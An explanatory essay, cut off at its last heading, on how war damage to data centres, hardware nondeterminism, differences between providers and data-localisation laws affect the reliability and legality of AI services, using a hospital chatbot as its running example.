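Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers, which were at two of the struck sites. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin expected the strikes to set Russian AI back further because Yandex could not easily replace the machines' American chips. But UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks* reports Yandex's claim that all three machines escaped damage and have been moved to new sites. Yandex has an obvious interest in saying so, and even if it is right, the machines could not train anything while they were being moved.

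### How a shared cause changes the odds

Some invented numbers show why several zones can give less protection than they seem to. Suppose a region has three zones, each with a 1% chance of failing for good in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now add a 0.1% chance of an event that destroys all three, such as a war. The total becomes

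0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand.

The risk is a thousand times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. Adding a fourth zone in the same region would reduce the risk of all the zones failing independently to one in a hundred million, but the total risk would barely change.

These figures are for losing every copy. A service can stop well before that. If it needs two working zones out of three, as S3 does for normal operation, the chance of an interruption from independent failures alone is

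(3 × 0.01² × 0.99) + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about one in 3,400.

On these assumptions, independent failures are about 300 times more likely to stop the service than to destroy every copy.

A copy in a second region helps if that region does not face the same dangers as the first. If each region had a 0.1% risk of total loss and the risks were independent, the chance of losing both would again be about one in a million. But the same war damaged the UAE and Bahrain regions within a day, although they were hundreds of kilometres apart. A UAE customer that kept its backups in Bahrain because it was close would have risked losing both the original data and the backups. On 2 March MongoDB still expected backups in Bahrain to keep working, but a month later it could not restore from them.

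When choosing a backup site, it makes sense to consider what could destroy both it and the main site. Distance is only a rough guide to this risk. The best site may be in another country, although some laws restrict backups abroad.

### Power, cooling and undersea cables

Zones can share less dramatic weaknesses. A rack of GPUs turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so the operator has to shut it down soon after the cooling fails, even if the chips still have power. In May 2026, AWS had what it called a thermal and power event in one zone of its largest American region. ScyllaDB (2026), a database company with customers there, saw no data loss and reported that the other zones were unaffected.

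*AWS Outage May 2026*, by the database software company SingleStore, however, quotes the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as saying that its systems could survive the loss of one zone but that it saw failures in several. Both accounts could be true, because buildings can have separate power and cooling while the software in one still depends on a service in another. AWS described a similar dependence in the UAE, where some services in its third zone suffered because they relied on the two damaged zones.

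Damage to an undersea cable disrupts the connection but doesn't affect stored data. If a ship's anchor cuts a cable between Canada and Ireland, traffic takes another route and the doctor's answer arrives a little later. In September 2025, cuts to cables in the Red Sea slowed some traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Microsoft rerouted it and the service kept running. A country with few cables is in greater danger, because several cuts together could put every foreign data centre out of reach. Iran's security chief warned in October 2026 that cables as well as data centres would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. For a hospital in a country with few cables, a model that runs locally has an advantage, provided that no part of it depends on a server abroad.

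### Surviving loss and exposing more copies

With theft the arithmetic runs the other way. Data survive if a single copy escapes destruction, while a secret survives only if nobody steals any copy. Suppose each site that holds a model's weights has an independent 1% chance of a theft each year. With 20 sites, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

With three sites it is about 3%. The higher figure comes with very little extra protection against loss, because three well-separated copies are already very unlikely to fail together.

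If all 20 sites shared a weakness that let thieves into either all of them or none, the calculated chance of at least one theft would fall to 1%, because a second stolen copy adds nothing to the first. But a weakness that opens 20 sites is worth a lot of effort to find, so the actual chance of a break-in would probably be well above 1%.

Backups of customers' data and copies of weights therefore call for different policies. The hospital's retrieval store may exist in only one place, and its loss would be permanent. A thief who copied it would harm that hospital's patients, but encrypting the backup and keeping the key elsewhere greatly reduces this risk. The hospital can keep several encrypted backups in places that are not exposed to the same dangers. It should also keep the key in more than one place and occasionally test whether its backups can be restored.

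The developer has the opposite problem because its weights already exist in every region where it runs the model, and one theft would expose the model everywhere. It can keep a few encrypted backups of the weights in vaults, as the hospital does with its documents. The copies used to answer requests are harder to protect, so a developer that wants to keep its service running after losing a region is better off reserving spare capacity at sites that already hold the weights than opening new sites.

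Spare capacity costs money and GPUs are scarce, so companies have a reason to keep less in reserve than a disaster would require. In November 2026, according to Vedomosti, Russian President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that requires commercial data centre operators to reserve 10% of their capacity for approved services during attacks and internet shutdowns. If an operator loses half its sites, as Yandex briefly did, a 10% reserve elsewhere will keep only the most important services running.

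Neither of the two policies fully fits a model that the hospital has trained further on its own letters. The hospital may have the only copy, and the weights may reveal what was in the letters. If the letters and the training instructions survive, the hospital can train the model again. It might therefore back up the letters and instructions carefully, keep one encrypted copy of the customised weights, and accept some delay after a disaster.

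### Building AI data centres in the Gulf

Gulf governments offer AI companies plentiful energy, money and land, which are hard to find together elsewhere. A data centre there is also close to local users and can serve customers who need their data processed in the country. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes the rapid growth of data centres in the region before the strikes.

The largest plan is a 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE, where OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that nobody had signed the lease more than a year after the campus was announced. Iran has explicitly threatened the site, and the UAE is revising its plans. Officials are considering smaller, dispersed facilities, underground construction and blast-resistant buildings, according to The Times of Israel.

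Martin argues that data centres in the region will remain at risk even after the war. They are large, fixed in place and slow to replace, and insurance there has become more expensive. Neither Amazon nor its competitors can reasonably promise customers that the disruption will not happen again. These points all seem right, but how much the risk matters depends on what the data centres are used for.

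Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Gulf site has a 3% chance each year of a strike that closes it for six months. Averaged over many years, that is about five and a half days of lost work a year. A company training a model might accept this in return for cheap power if it regularly saves its progress to another continent and can wait for other chips. A hospital in Abu Dhabi could not accept six months without its chatbot, but it could use a local site if it had arranged for another region to take over. Both should also keep copies elsewhere of any data they store at the site.

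The average also doesn't show how the harm depends on the size of the site. If an attack closes a small site, other regions can probably absorb its work. But no company is likely to have gigawatts of idle GPUs to replace a whole campus, so a developer that relied on the campus for much of its capacity would have to cut service to customers everywhere. Splitting the campus into several sites would limit the damage from one attack, but it would also add copies of the weights to guard. Building underground avoids the extra copies but costs more, and the power lines and much of the cooling equipment would presumably remain above ground.

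Moving workloads out of the Gulf reduces the risk of attack but does not remove it. AWS advised its Gulf customers to move to Europe, Asia or the United States, and those regions are safer from drones for now. But the analyst Sam Winter-Levy, quoted by Kahn (2026), expects physical attacks on data centres to become more common in the Middle East and elsewhere as AI grows in importance. The Gulf looks reasonable as one of several regions for work that can move or wait, but a campus there is much harder to justify if it is too large for any other region to replace.

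## Whether a model's answers depend on where it runs

If the Irish data centre fails and the Canadian hospital's requests move to Frankfurt, the doctors will probably assume that the restored chatbot answers as it did before. Its consistency depends on the machines and software at the two sites. Even a consistent chatbot may be unsuitable for a Canadian hospital if, for example, it always follows an American guideline that is wrong for a patient in Toronto.

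### Deliberate randomness

Some variation is intentional, because the system picks each next token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the system always picks the most probable token.

When some randomness is left on, the same service can give different answers to the same question. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same prompt gave inconsistent responses for up to 21% of prompts. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek's official service one question about American securities law three times and got one right answer and two wrong ones. So a different answer from the hospital's chatbot after a move to Frankfurt is not, by itself, evidence that the move caused the change. To find out, the hospital would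 have to ask many questions several times at both sites and compare the results.

### How rounding can change a word

At a temperature of zero, the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers store most fractions only approximately and round after each step, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit format:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

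0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Language models usually work with much coarser numbers, which take less memory and are faster to process. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If it starts with 1, each small number is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1 after each addition.

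For each word a model produces, the chips compute many long sums by splitting them into pieces that they add separately. The split depends on the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the work and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The resulting differences in probability are usually too small to matter, but they can reverse the order of two words that are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model then continues from a different word, so the rest of the answer may also differ.

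Yuan and colleagues tested four small models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with random sampling off. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or about three of the competition's 30 questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Doing the calculation in 32-bit numbers removed the variation on the competition and nearly all of it elsewhere, but used more memory and was slower.

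Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to variable timing among the GPU's parallel parts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, argues that the main cause is changing batch size. It reports that the same multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same result every time, but that the batch size changes with the number of other customers, and the software then splits the sums differently. On this account, a doctor's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although none of their text enters the answer.

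The company's experiment supports this. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the calculations with versions whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

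Both birthplaces are correct, and differences in wording are much more common than differences in substance. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that, with the batch-size fix on, Google's open model Gemma 4 produced identical output for each of 70 prompts in 700 runs over two days, even when a prompt ran to about 130,000 tokens. In a related test with the fix off, the full text varied for 58 of the 70 prompts. The final label, which is what the tool is for, varied for only five, though that would still be a lot for a hospital.

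### When geography matters

Distance itself does not change a model's answers. Data centres in Dublin and Frankfurt should produce the same text if they use the same weights, chips, software and settings, and process the same batch of requests. Even with the effect of batch size removed, sites with different hardware or software versions may produce different text.

Such differences between sites are plausible, because an operator may have newer GPUs in one region than in another, or update its software one region at a time. Sometimes the model itself differs, as with the OpenAI customers in the Emirates who can run only an older model locally. A global endpoint can send a customer's requests to several sites in one afternoon. *HACO* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure also offers such an endpoint.

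A model's answers can also change over time within a single region. In the medical-device study, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of a prompt on any one day. But the label changed from one day to the next for one prompt on one of Google's two services and for two prompts on the other, even though the model's name stayed the same, so testing on a single day would have missed the changes.

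Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the clearest account of how differences between servers can affect users. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Between August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse.

From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's Bedrock, the share never rose above 0.18%, and on Google's cloud it stayed below 0.0004%.

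On 25 August, a configuration error on Anthropic's own servers with Google chips began giving high probabilities to words that should have been very unlikely. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle.

The remaining fault came from an attempt to fix a rounding problem, in which parts of the system using 16-bit numbers and parts using 32-bit numbers calculated different words as the most probable. The new code exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. For certain batch sizes, this bug could make the system drop the most probable word. Neither this fault nor the Thai greetings affected customers who bought Claude through Amazon or Google.

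Two hospitals on the same street could therefore have received answers of different quality from the same Claude model on the same day if one bought access from Anthropic and the other from Amazon. Anthropic's usual tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day.

### The same open model from different companies

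The differences can be much larger when a developer publishes a model's weights, because any company can then run them in its own way. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition 32 times at each provider. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the model scored 93.3% at most of the providers, 80% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so it was arguably not offering the same model. Azure was running old software that ignored the customer's setting for reasoning effort. Microsoft fixed this, and within days Azure also scored 93.3%.

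Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a broader test, in which the research organisation ran several open models on 198 difficult science questions and averaged four runs per provider. Scores for GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, ranged from about 80% at the best of 15 providers to below 40% at the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. But some providers had rejected requests when they were busy, or returned empty or incomplete answers, which Epoch counted as wrong after up to three retries. The low scores partly reflect these failures, and the model was not necessarily reasoning any worse. Providers also served GLM-4.6, which was new, noticeably worse than older models. This is a reason for a hospital not to switch to a model in the week it comes out.

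Even with everything else equal, the choice of inference software can change a model's answers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that it often changed accuracy by several percentage points, although 19 of 20 comparisons still ranked the models in the same order. More individual answers changed than the difference in accuracy would indicate, because gains and losses cancel out. If a new version of the software corrects five answers in a hundred and spoils five others, the score stays the same even though ten answers have changed.

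Small files that accompany the weights can also cause differences. One of these, the chat template, sets how the server lays out a conversation for the model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, updated the templates for Kimi K2 after releasing it, and *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of the popular inference program vLLM, recommends using only copies with the newer templates. Two data centres with identical weights could therefore produce different answers because one downloaded the files earlier. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot reports widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions of Kimi. It also released tests that providers can run on their own installations. The tests took about 15 hours on two large servers.

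A service's answers can differ from the original model's without being worse. *DiFR* (2025) used 2,000 prompts to compare five public services running a small Llama model with a reference copy. Some services' outputs diverged much more than others', but the cause could be anything from heavy compression to a harmless difference in the template. An earlier audit flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services as different from a reference version. *AgentProv* (2026), which cites that audit, warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag honest providers, because a provider's hidden instructions to the model change its wording. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a way to catch providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, but its method also has to allow for many legitimate ways of serving the real one.

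In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) conclude that customers should treat each combination of model, provider and time as a separate product. They work for a company that compares providers and routes requests between them, so the conclusion suits their business, but it seems right. They did not measure the quality of answers, but they found that providers accept different lengths of text for the same model, so a patient's record might fit at one provider and be too long for another.

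The user's country can also affect the answers, by limiting which services are available. OpenAI does not offer direct access to its models in China, Russia or Iran, for example, and unofficial resellers sell access instead. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 of these resellers, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and tested three. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions from an American medical exam correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model they examined, 11 failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised. The model that two resellers sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

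Substitution may not explain the medical result, however, because Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers. Either something else was degrading its answers or the test was wrong. In a controlled trial, the test missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. Whatever the cause, a doctor who could use only these resellers would have a much less accurate tool than one who could buy from Google, and moving the resellers' servers would not help.

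### Why a local server does not make a model local

Even if all the providers available to the hospital run the same model faithfully, the model may be unsuitable. Canadian laboratories report blood glucose in millimoles per litre, and a reading of 7 is somewhat high. American laboratories use milligrams per decilitre, in which 7 would be life-threateningly low. A model that learned mainly from American notes might misread a Canadian one, whether it runs in Toronto or Virginia.

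A language model reproduces patterns in its training data. Law and professional practice differ between communities, so a model trained on one community's material will tend to answer as that community would. Moving the hardware doesn't change what the model has learned. Gillibrand and Draper make this argument about legal tools.

Gillibrand and Draper distinguish data from information. The nine digits 123456789 could be an ordinary number, an American's social security number or a company's tax number, depending on the context. A law that controls where the digits are stored does not help a tool interpret them correctly. Gillibrand and Draper therefore call the usual focus on the location of data and hardware "somewhat misguided" and propose informational sovereignty as an alternative to digital sovereignty. They organise both under four headings adapted from the political scientist Stephen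 Krasner's work on sovereignty.

| | Digital sovereignty | Informational sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Control over data | Training only on observations of, or interactions with, people from the jurisdiction |
| Territory | Control over networks, servers and software | The community's practitioners and systems, without a geographical limit |
| Recognition | A state's power to set and enforce its own digital rules | Outputs that people can audit, to check that they consistently reflect accepted practitioners |
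| Regulation of borders | Protection against cyber attacks and espionage | Outputs that nobody can alter as they pass between systems |

Gillibrand and Draper want lawyers to be a main source of the training material, because lawyers already answer to professional regulators. Where the law requires a particular result, they also want programmers to write procedural rules directly into the tool.

A model's location does not make it suitable, and cloud regions do not match legal jurisdictions. For example, a patient generally has two years to sue a doctor in Ontario and three in Quebec, so a promise to run the model "in Canada" could not determine which answer is correct.

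But they go too far in saying that suitability is based "solely" on how well a tool represents the people it serves. A model trained on excellent Ontario material would still be unsuitable on a server that cut its answers short. They could class this as the reliability risk they have already conceded, but their own auditing requirement makes reliability hard to separate from suitability. An auditor's approval of a tool's answers at one site may not apply at another that runs different software.

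### Whether training must be limited to local people

The more controversial part of the proposal is the rule under "Population", which limits training to people from the jurisdiction. The argument about what a model observes supports requiring the model to learn enough about the place where people will use it, but not forbidding it to learn from anywhere else.

Small jurisdictions would have particular trouble with the strict rule, because Gillibrand and Draper also say that the training data must be substantial enough to give general and predictable results. The Canadian province of Prince Edward Island has fewer than 200,000 people, and its lawyers have written far too little to teach a model English or law. A model must learn its general abilities from a much larger body of text.

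Law and medicine also cross borders. Canadian and Irish courts sometimes rely on English decisions, and a doctor in Toronto may treat a patient based on a trial in Sweden. Gillibrand and Draper partly accept this, since they would allow foreign law that local lawyers would ordinarily cite. With that exception, the rule is about relevance, which is easier to defend than a rule about where the writers come from.

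Local data can also be bad. Gillibrand and Draper describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used AI to check applications. The system was much more likely to flag families from ethnic minorities as fraudulent, and the scandal pushed more than 20,000 people into economic distress. Gillibrand and Draper attribute the result to racism within the institution. Stricter limits on foreign data would not have prevented it, because a Dutch authority was judging applications for Dutch benefits. A model that faithfully reflected the authority's past decisions would have repeated the discrimination.

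Another of their examples, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows that training on local material doesn't guarantee accuracy. In this 2023 case, a lawyer gave a federal court in New York a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented and nobody had checked. American federal law is probably among the best represented in any large model's training data.

The best reason for a strict rule is that it is hard to detect when a model mixes laws from different jurisdictions. A broadly trained model may slip a Quebec deadline into an answer about Ontario, and someone who cannot afford a lawyer is unlikely to notice. A model that has never seen Quebec law cannot make that mistake. Gillibrand and Draper also argue that a community should not accept a tool trained on outsiders as legitimate, just as a court would not accept a precedent from someone with no authority to practise there. This argument has some force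 if the tool decides cases, but if it only helps a judge or lawyer find the law, the decision must still be made by someone the community has authorised.

The simplest of the less drastic ways to adapt a tool to a place is to name the jurisdiction in the instructions to a broadly trained model. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if the model has learned enough about that jurisdiction and does not confuse it with others.

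A hospital or law firm can also fine-tune a model on local material. This works well for conventions such as units, abbreviations and the layout of a discharge letter, but less well for rules that change, because each change may require more training. Fine-tuning also makes the model's answers depend on location, because the customised weights have to be present wherever it runs. If the hospital's requests move to a region that has only the standard weights, the chatbot will answer without its local training but sound just as confident.

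Retrieval suits changing rules better. The tool can look up the current Ontario statute or the hospital's own guideline, and the doctor can check the passage. The hospital can replace an outdated guideline the same day without retraining the model. But the search may return the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* reports that turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. A small store of approved local documents should do better than the open web, but someone has to keep it up to date.

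For most legal and medical assistants, the best starting point seems to be a broad model that retrieves local rules, with fine-tuning for local habits where it helps. Gillibrand and Draper's rule fits better when the tool has to predict something local, such as how long cases take in a particular court, because foreign records would be of little use for that.

Any of these tools needs testing on local questions, because common tests also draw on material from particular countries. The medical questions in Zhang and colleagues' study come from the American licensing exam, and their legal example concerns an American securities rule. A high score on them suggests that a model knows much about medicine and law, but a Toronto hospital would learn little from it about how well the model handles Canadian units or Ontario law. The hospital's doctors and lawyers would have to write some of the questions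 themselves.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar but weaker position to Gillibrand and Draper's. They saw support for their idea in Article 10(4) of the draft. The final version, adopted in 2024, requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. It does not limit the data to that setting or mention where the servers are. High-risk systems include tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not most chatbots for private lawyers. A developer could probably comply with a model that was trained on text from across the internet and runs in Virginia, if it used suitable local data to adapt and test the tool.

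## Rules that keep data and models inside a country

Many laws restrict where developers can put their servers, though the AI Act does not. Some require a copy of certain data to stay in the country, and stricter ones require the data to be processed there too. Others let data leave under certain conditions, or bar people connected with particular countries from accessing it, wherever it is stored.

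### Four kinds of rule

Since 2015, Russia's law on personal data has required companies that collect Russian citizens' data to record and store it in databases in Russia. An amendment in force since July 2025 bans them from using foreign databases when they collect the data. Once the data is stored in Russia, a company may send a copy abroad if it notifies the regulator, which can object.

India's central bank requires payment companies to store the full transaction data for domestic payments only in India. Companies may process a payment abroad, but they must delete the foreign copy within about a day afterward.

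The United Arab Emirates' 2019 law on technology in health care forbids storing, processing, generating or transferring health data outside the country unless a minister allows it, as one did in 2021 for some research and telemedicine. If a hospital in Abu Dhabi sends a patient's notes to a model in Ireland for a summary, the model processes health data abroad and generates more in the summary, even if it stores none.

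The EU's GDPR allows transfers of personal data to other countries under certain conditions. Transfers are easiest when the European Commission has decided that the destination country protects personal data adequately. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) listed 15 countries and territories with such decisions, including Canada, Japan and the United States. For most other destinations, an organisation signs standard contract clauses with the recipient and has to check for itself that local law will not prevent the recipient from following them.

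The American approval covers only companies that have joined a framework, and the EU's highest court struck down its two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020. According to Mondaq's *June Data Wrap*, the current framework became less secure in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The EU had based its approval partly on the independence of American oversight bodies. A French hospital's transfers could therefore become unlawful even if the servers stay in the same place.

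The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect in April 2025, mainly governs who can access the data. It names six countries of concern. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists them as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. According to the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), the rule also applies to "covered persons". These include companies based in those countries or at least half owned from them, foreign employees of those companies in other countries, and foreigners who live mainly in the countries of concern.

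What the rule restricts cannot be predicted from the location of servers. An engineer in Toronto who works for a company headquartered in China is a covered person, but a Chinese citizen living in the United States normally is not. An American institution can do medical research with American staff in its own laboratory in a country of concern without triggering the rule, as long as it makes no agreement that gives a covered person access to the data.

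The rule applies above certain amounts, such as health data on more than 10,000 Americans or genomes from more than 100, counted over 12 months. It forbids selling or licensing such data to covered persons, but allows most contracts with suppliers and employees if the American party meets set security requirements. Encrypted and anonymised data count towards the totals, so an American hospital that kept an encrypted backup with a Chinese cloud company would still have to comply, even if it held the only key at home.

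### Which parts of an AI tool the rules cover

| Rule | Prompts | Training data and retrieval stores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, personal data | If the service records citizens' data | If they hold data collected from citizens | Unclear |
| UAE, health data | If they contain health data | If they contain health data | Perhaps, if patients' data can be extracted |
| EU, GDPR | If an organisation sends personal data | If they contain personal data | If personal data can be extracted |
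| US, bulk sensitive data | Once they add up to a bulk amount | Above the bulk amount | If the model can reproduce bulk data |

The entries on weights for Russia and the UAE are interpretations, since neither law was written with trained models in mind. The American rule includes an example about a trained model, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*. In it, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data about Americans, and the chatbot can reproduce some of that data. The subsidiary breaks the rule if it sells access to covered persons, including its parent company, because it should have known that they could extract the data. Giving the parent the weights would presumably be at least as serious a violation.

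These four laws do little to keep a general model inside a country. None of them stops a developer from copying the weights to another country if nobody can extract protected data from the weights.

With prompts, it matters who sends them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions for a transfer under the GDPR:

1. The sender is an organisation to which the GDPR applies for that processing.
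2. It sends the data to another organisation or makes them available to it.
3. The recipient is outside the European Economic Area.

A patient in Lyon who types her own symptoms into a chatbot run by a US company does not make a transfer under the GDPR, because she is not an organisation handling somebody else's data. If her hospital doctor sends the same symptoms to that company, the hospital makes a transfer and needs a legal basis for it. The company may have to follow the rest of the GDPR in both cases.

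### When looking at a screen exports data

An organisation can meet the second condition without moving a file, because the EDPB also counts data as made available when the organisation lets another view them from abroad, even if only on a screen during technical support.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) applied this idea to TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. TikTok said it kept European users' data outside China, and Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026) lists the storage locations as Singapore, the United States and Malaysia. But ByteDance staff in China could access the data remotely for work including research, customer support and content moderation.

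TikTok accepted that letting staff in China view data stored elsewhere was a transfer, and that Chinese security laws fall short of European standards. But it argued that the Chinese authorities can lawfully demand only data stored in China, not data that staff merely view from there.

The regulator answered that viewing data involves processing it. When an engineer in Beijing opens a record held in Singapore, the server sends a copy, and the engineer's computer has to hold it in memory to display it. Readable data is then temporarily on a machine in China. Ireland's High Court took the same view in June 2026. Bateman's *Data transfers at the Irish courts* describes the court's reasoning as covering data held briefly in the memory of a laptop in Beijing. TikTok had not examined whether Chinese authorities could demand data while it was held in memory.

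Encryption did not make the arrangement acceptable to the regulator. According to Simmons & Simmons, the regulator regarded TikTok's safeguards as general security measures that keep out unauthorized users but could not stop an authority with a legal right to the data. An engineer who needs to read a record must have it decrypted, and an official can then demand it from the engineer.

The regulator fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend the transfers. In *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025), TikTok told the High Court that complying would cost billions of euros, and the court put the order on hold. In June 2026 the court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law but cancelled the suspension order. According to Mondaq's *Verify, Guarantee, Demonstrate*, the regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and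 had not explained why TikTok's newer protections made no difference. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported that the regulator was reconsidering what to order by the end of that month.

TikTok lost because it had to show that Europeans' data were protected and failed to do so. The High Court held that a gap in TikTok's own assessment was enough, so the regulator did not have to work out what Chinese law allows. People sometimes cite the case as proof that the Chinese government read the data or could have, but the decision did not establish either. TikTok's argument about territory may still be right.

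If a hospital in Lyon uses a chatbot in Frankfurt and a support engineer in India opens its conversation logs, the hospital's data have been transferred to India, and someone has to assess Indian law. This is true even if the engineer works for another company in the provider's group. But if one of the hospital's own doctors checks a record from a conference in Singapore, the EDPB's approach treats that as internal processing and not as a transfer, although the laptop handles the data the same way. China appears to have a similar rule for outgoing data. According to Mondaq's *TikTok案之后，中企出海欧洲数据跨境合规如何破局*, a guide for Chinese companies, China's personal information law also counts remote access from abroad as an export.

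### The case for localisation

A state that keeps data within its borders can use its ordinary powers over that data. A judge in Toronto can send investigators to a data centre in Ontario to copy the logs, question the administrators and take the disks if the company refuses. For a data centre abroad, the judge mostly has to rely on the company's cooperation or a treaty.

The Irish regulator's inquiry into TikTok is good evidence that being able to inspect data matters. For most of the three and a half years the inquiry lasted, TikTok told the regulator that it stored no European data in China. In April 2025 it admitted that this was wrong and that it had found some there two months earlier. The regulator learned of the error because TikTok reported it, and Irish inspectors would have had little chance of checking a Chinese data centre themselves. That July, the regulator opened a second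 inquiry, about the stored data. Localisation would not have solved the problem completely, because an inspector who finds a copy in Dublin cannot confirm that there is no other copy in Beijing.

A regulator can enforce a local storage rule even when the data are abroad, if the company wants to do business in the country. India's central bank required local storage so that its supervisors had full access to payment data. When it decided that Mastercard had not complied, it barred the company from taking on new Indian customers for nearly a year from July 2021. The penalty worked because Mastercard wanted Indian business, so it did not depend on where the data were. Local servers matter more for enforcement when a company has little else to lose in the country.

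The other argument for localisation is reliability. A chatbot that runs entirely inside the country can keep working when an international cable is cut or governments are in dispute. But most localisation laws do not require the model, the encryption keys and the system that signs doctors in to work without a foreign connection.

Both arguments strongly support keeping a copy at home. They are much weaker reasons to ban a second copy abroad, since a court in Toronto can seize the Canadian disks whether or not there is a backup in Ireland. Secrecy is a better reason for a ban, because every foreign copy is one more target for other governments and thieves. The Russian type of rule therefore provides most of the benefits of access and continuity while still allowing a foreign backup. The Indian and Emirati types provide more secrecy but less resilience.

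### One country, one set of dangers

*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) argues that localisation made the damage from the strikes in the Gulf worse. Governments there require certain public data to stay in the country, and suppliers who want government contracts must also host their data locally. As a result, banks, shops and ministries store their data in the same few buildings, which makes those buildings more attractive targets.

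The risk of keeping every copy in one country depends partly on the country's size. Russia can require local storage and still have data centres a thousand kilometres apart, although last October's strikes on Yandex showed that distance gives only limited protection within a country at war. Bahrain is about 50 kilometres long, so a rule that keeps every copy there almost guarantees that one war can reach them all.

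Separate national sites are also expensive. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) mentions a common complaint from international banks, that they have to duplicate their data storage across the Gulf. With AI, the bill includes GPUs. Suppose a hospital group works in six countries and needs 10 servers in each. If every country requires its own standby site at home, the group needs

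6 × (10 + 10) = 120 servers.

If the countries let one shared standby site take over for any of them, it needs

(6 × 10) + 10 = 70 servers.

The cheaper plan fails if two countries lose their sites at once, as the UAE and Bahrain nearly did. Adding a second shared standby site would cover that case and bring the total to only 80.

The most serious objection to these rules is that they can block failover to another country when damage to the local site makes it most necessary. A hospital in Abu Dhabi with a working standby system in Frankfurt might have to choose between leaving its doctors without their AI tool and breaking the health data law. Abuwasel makes the same point about emergency moves in general, and adds that companies required to keep their backups in the damaged region might lose them permanently.

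### What the Gulf allowed after the strikes

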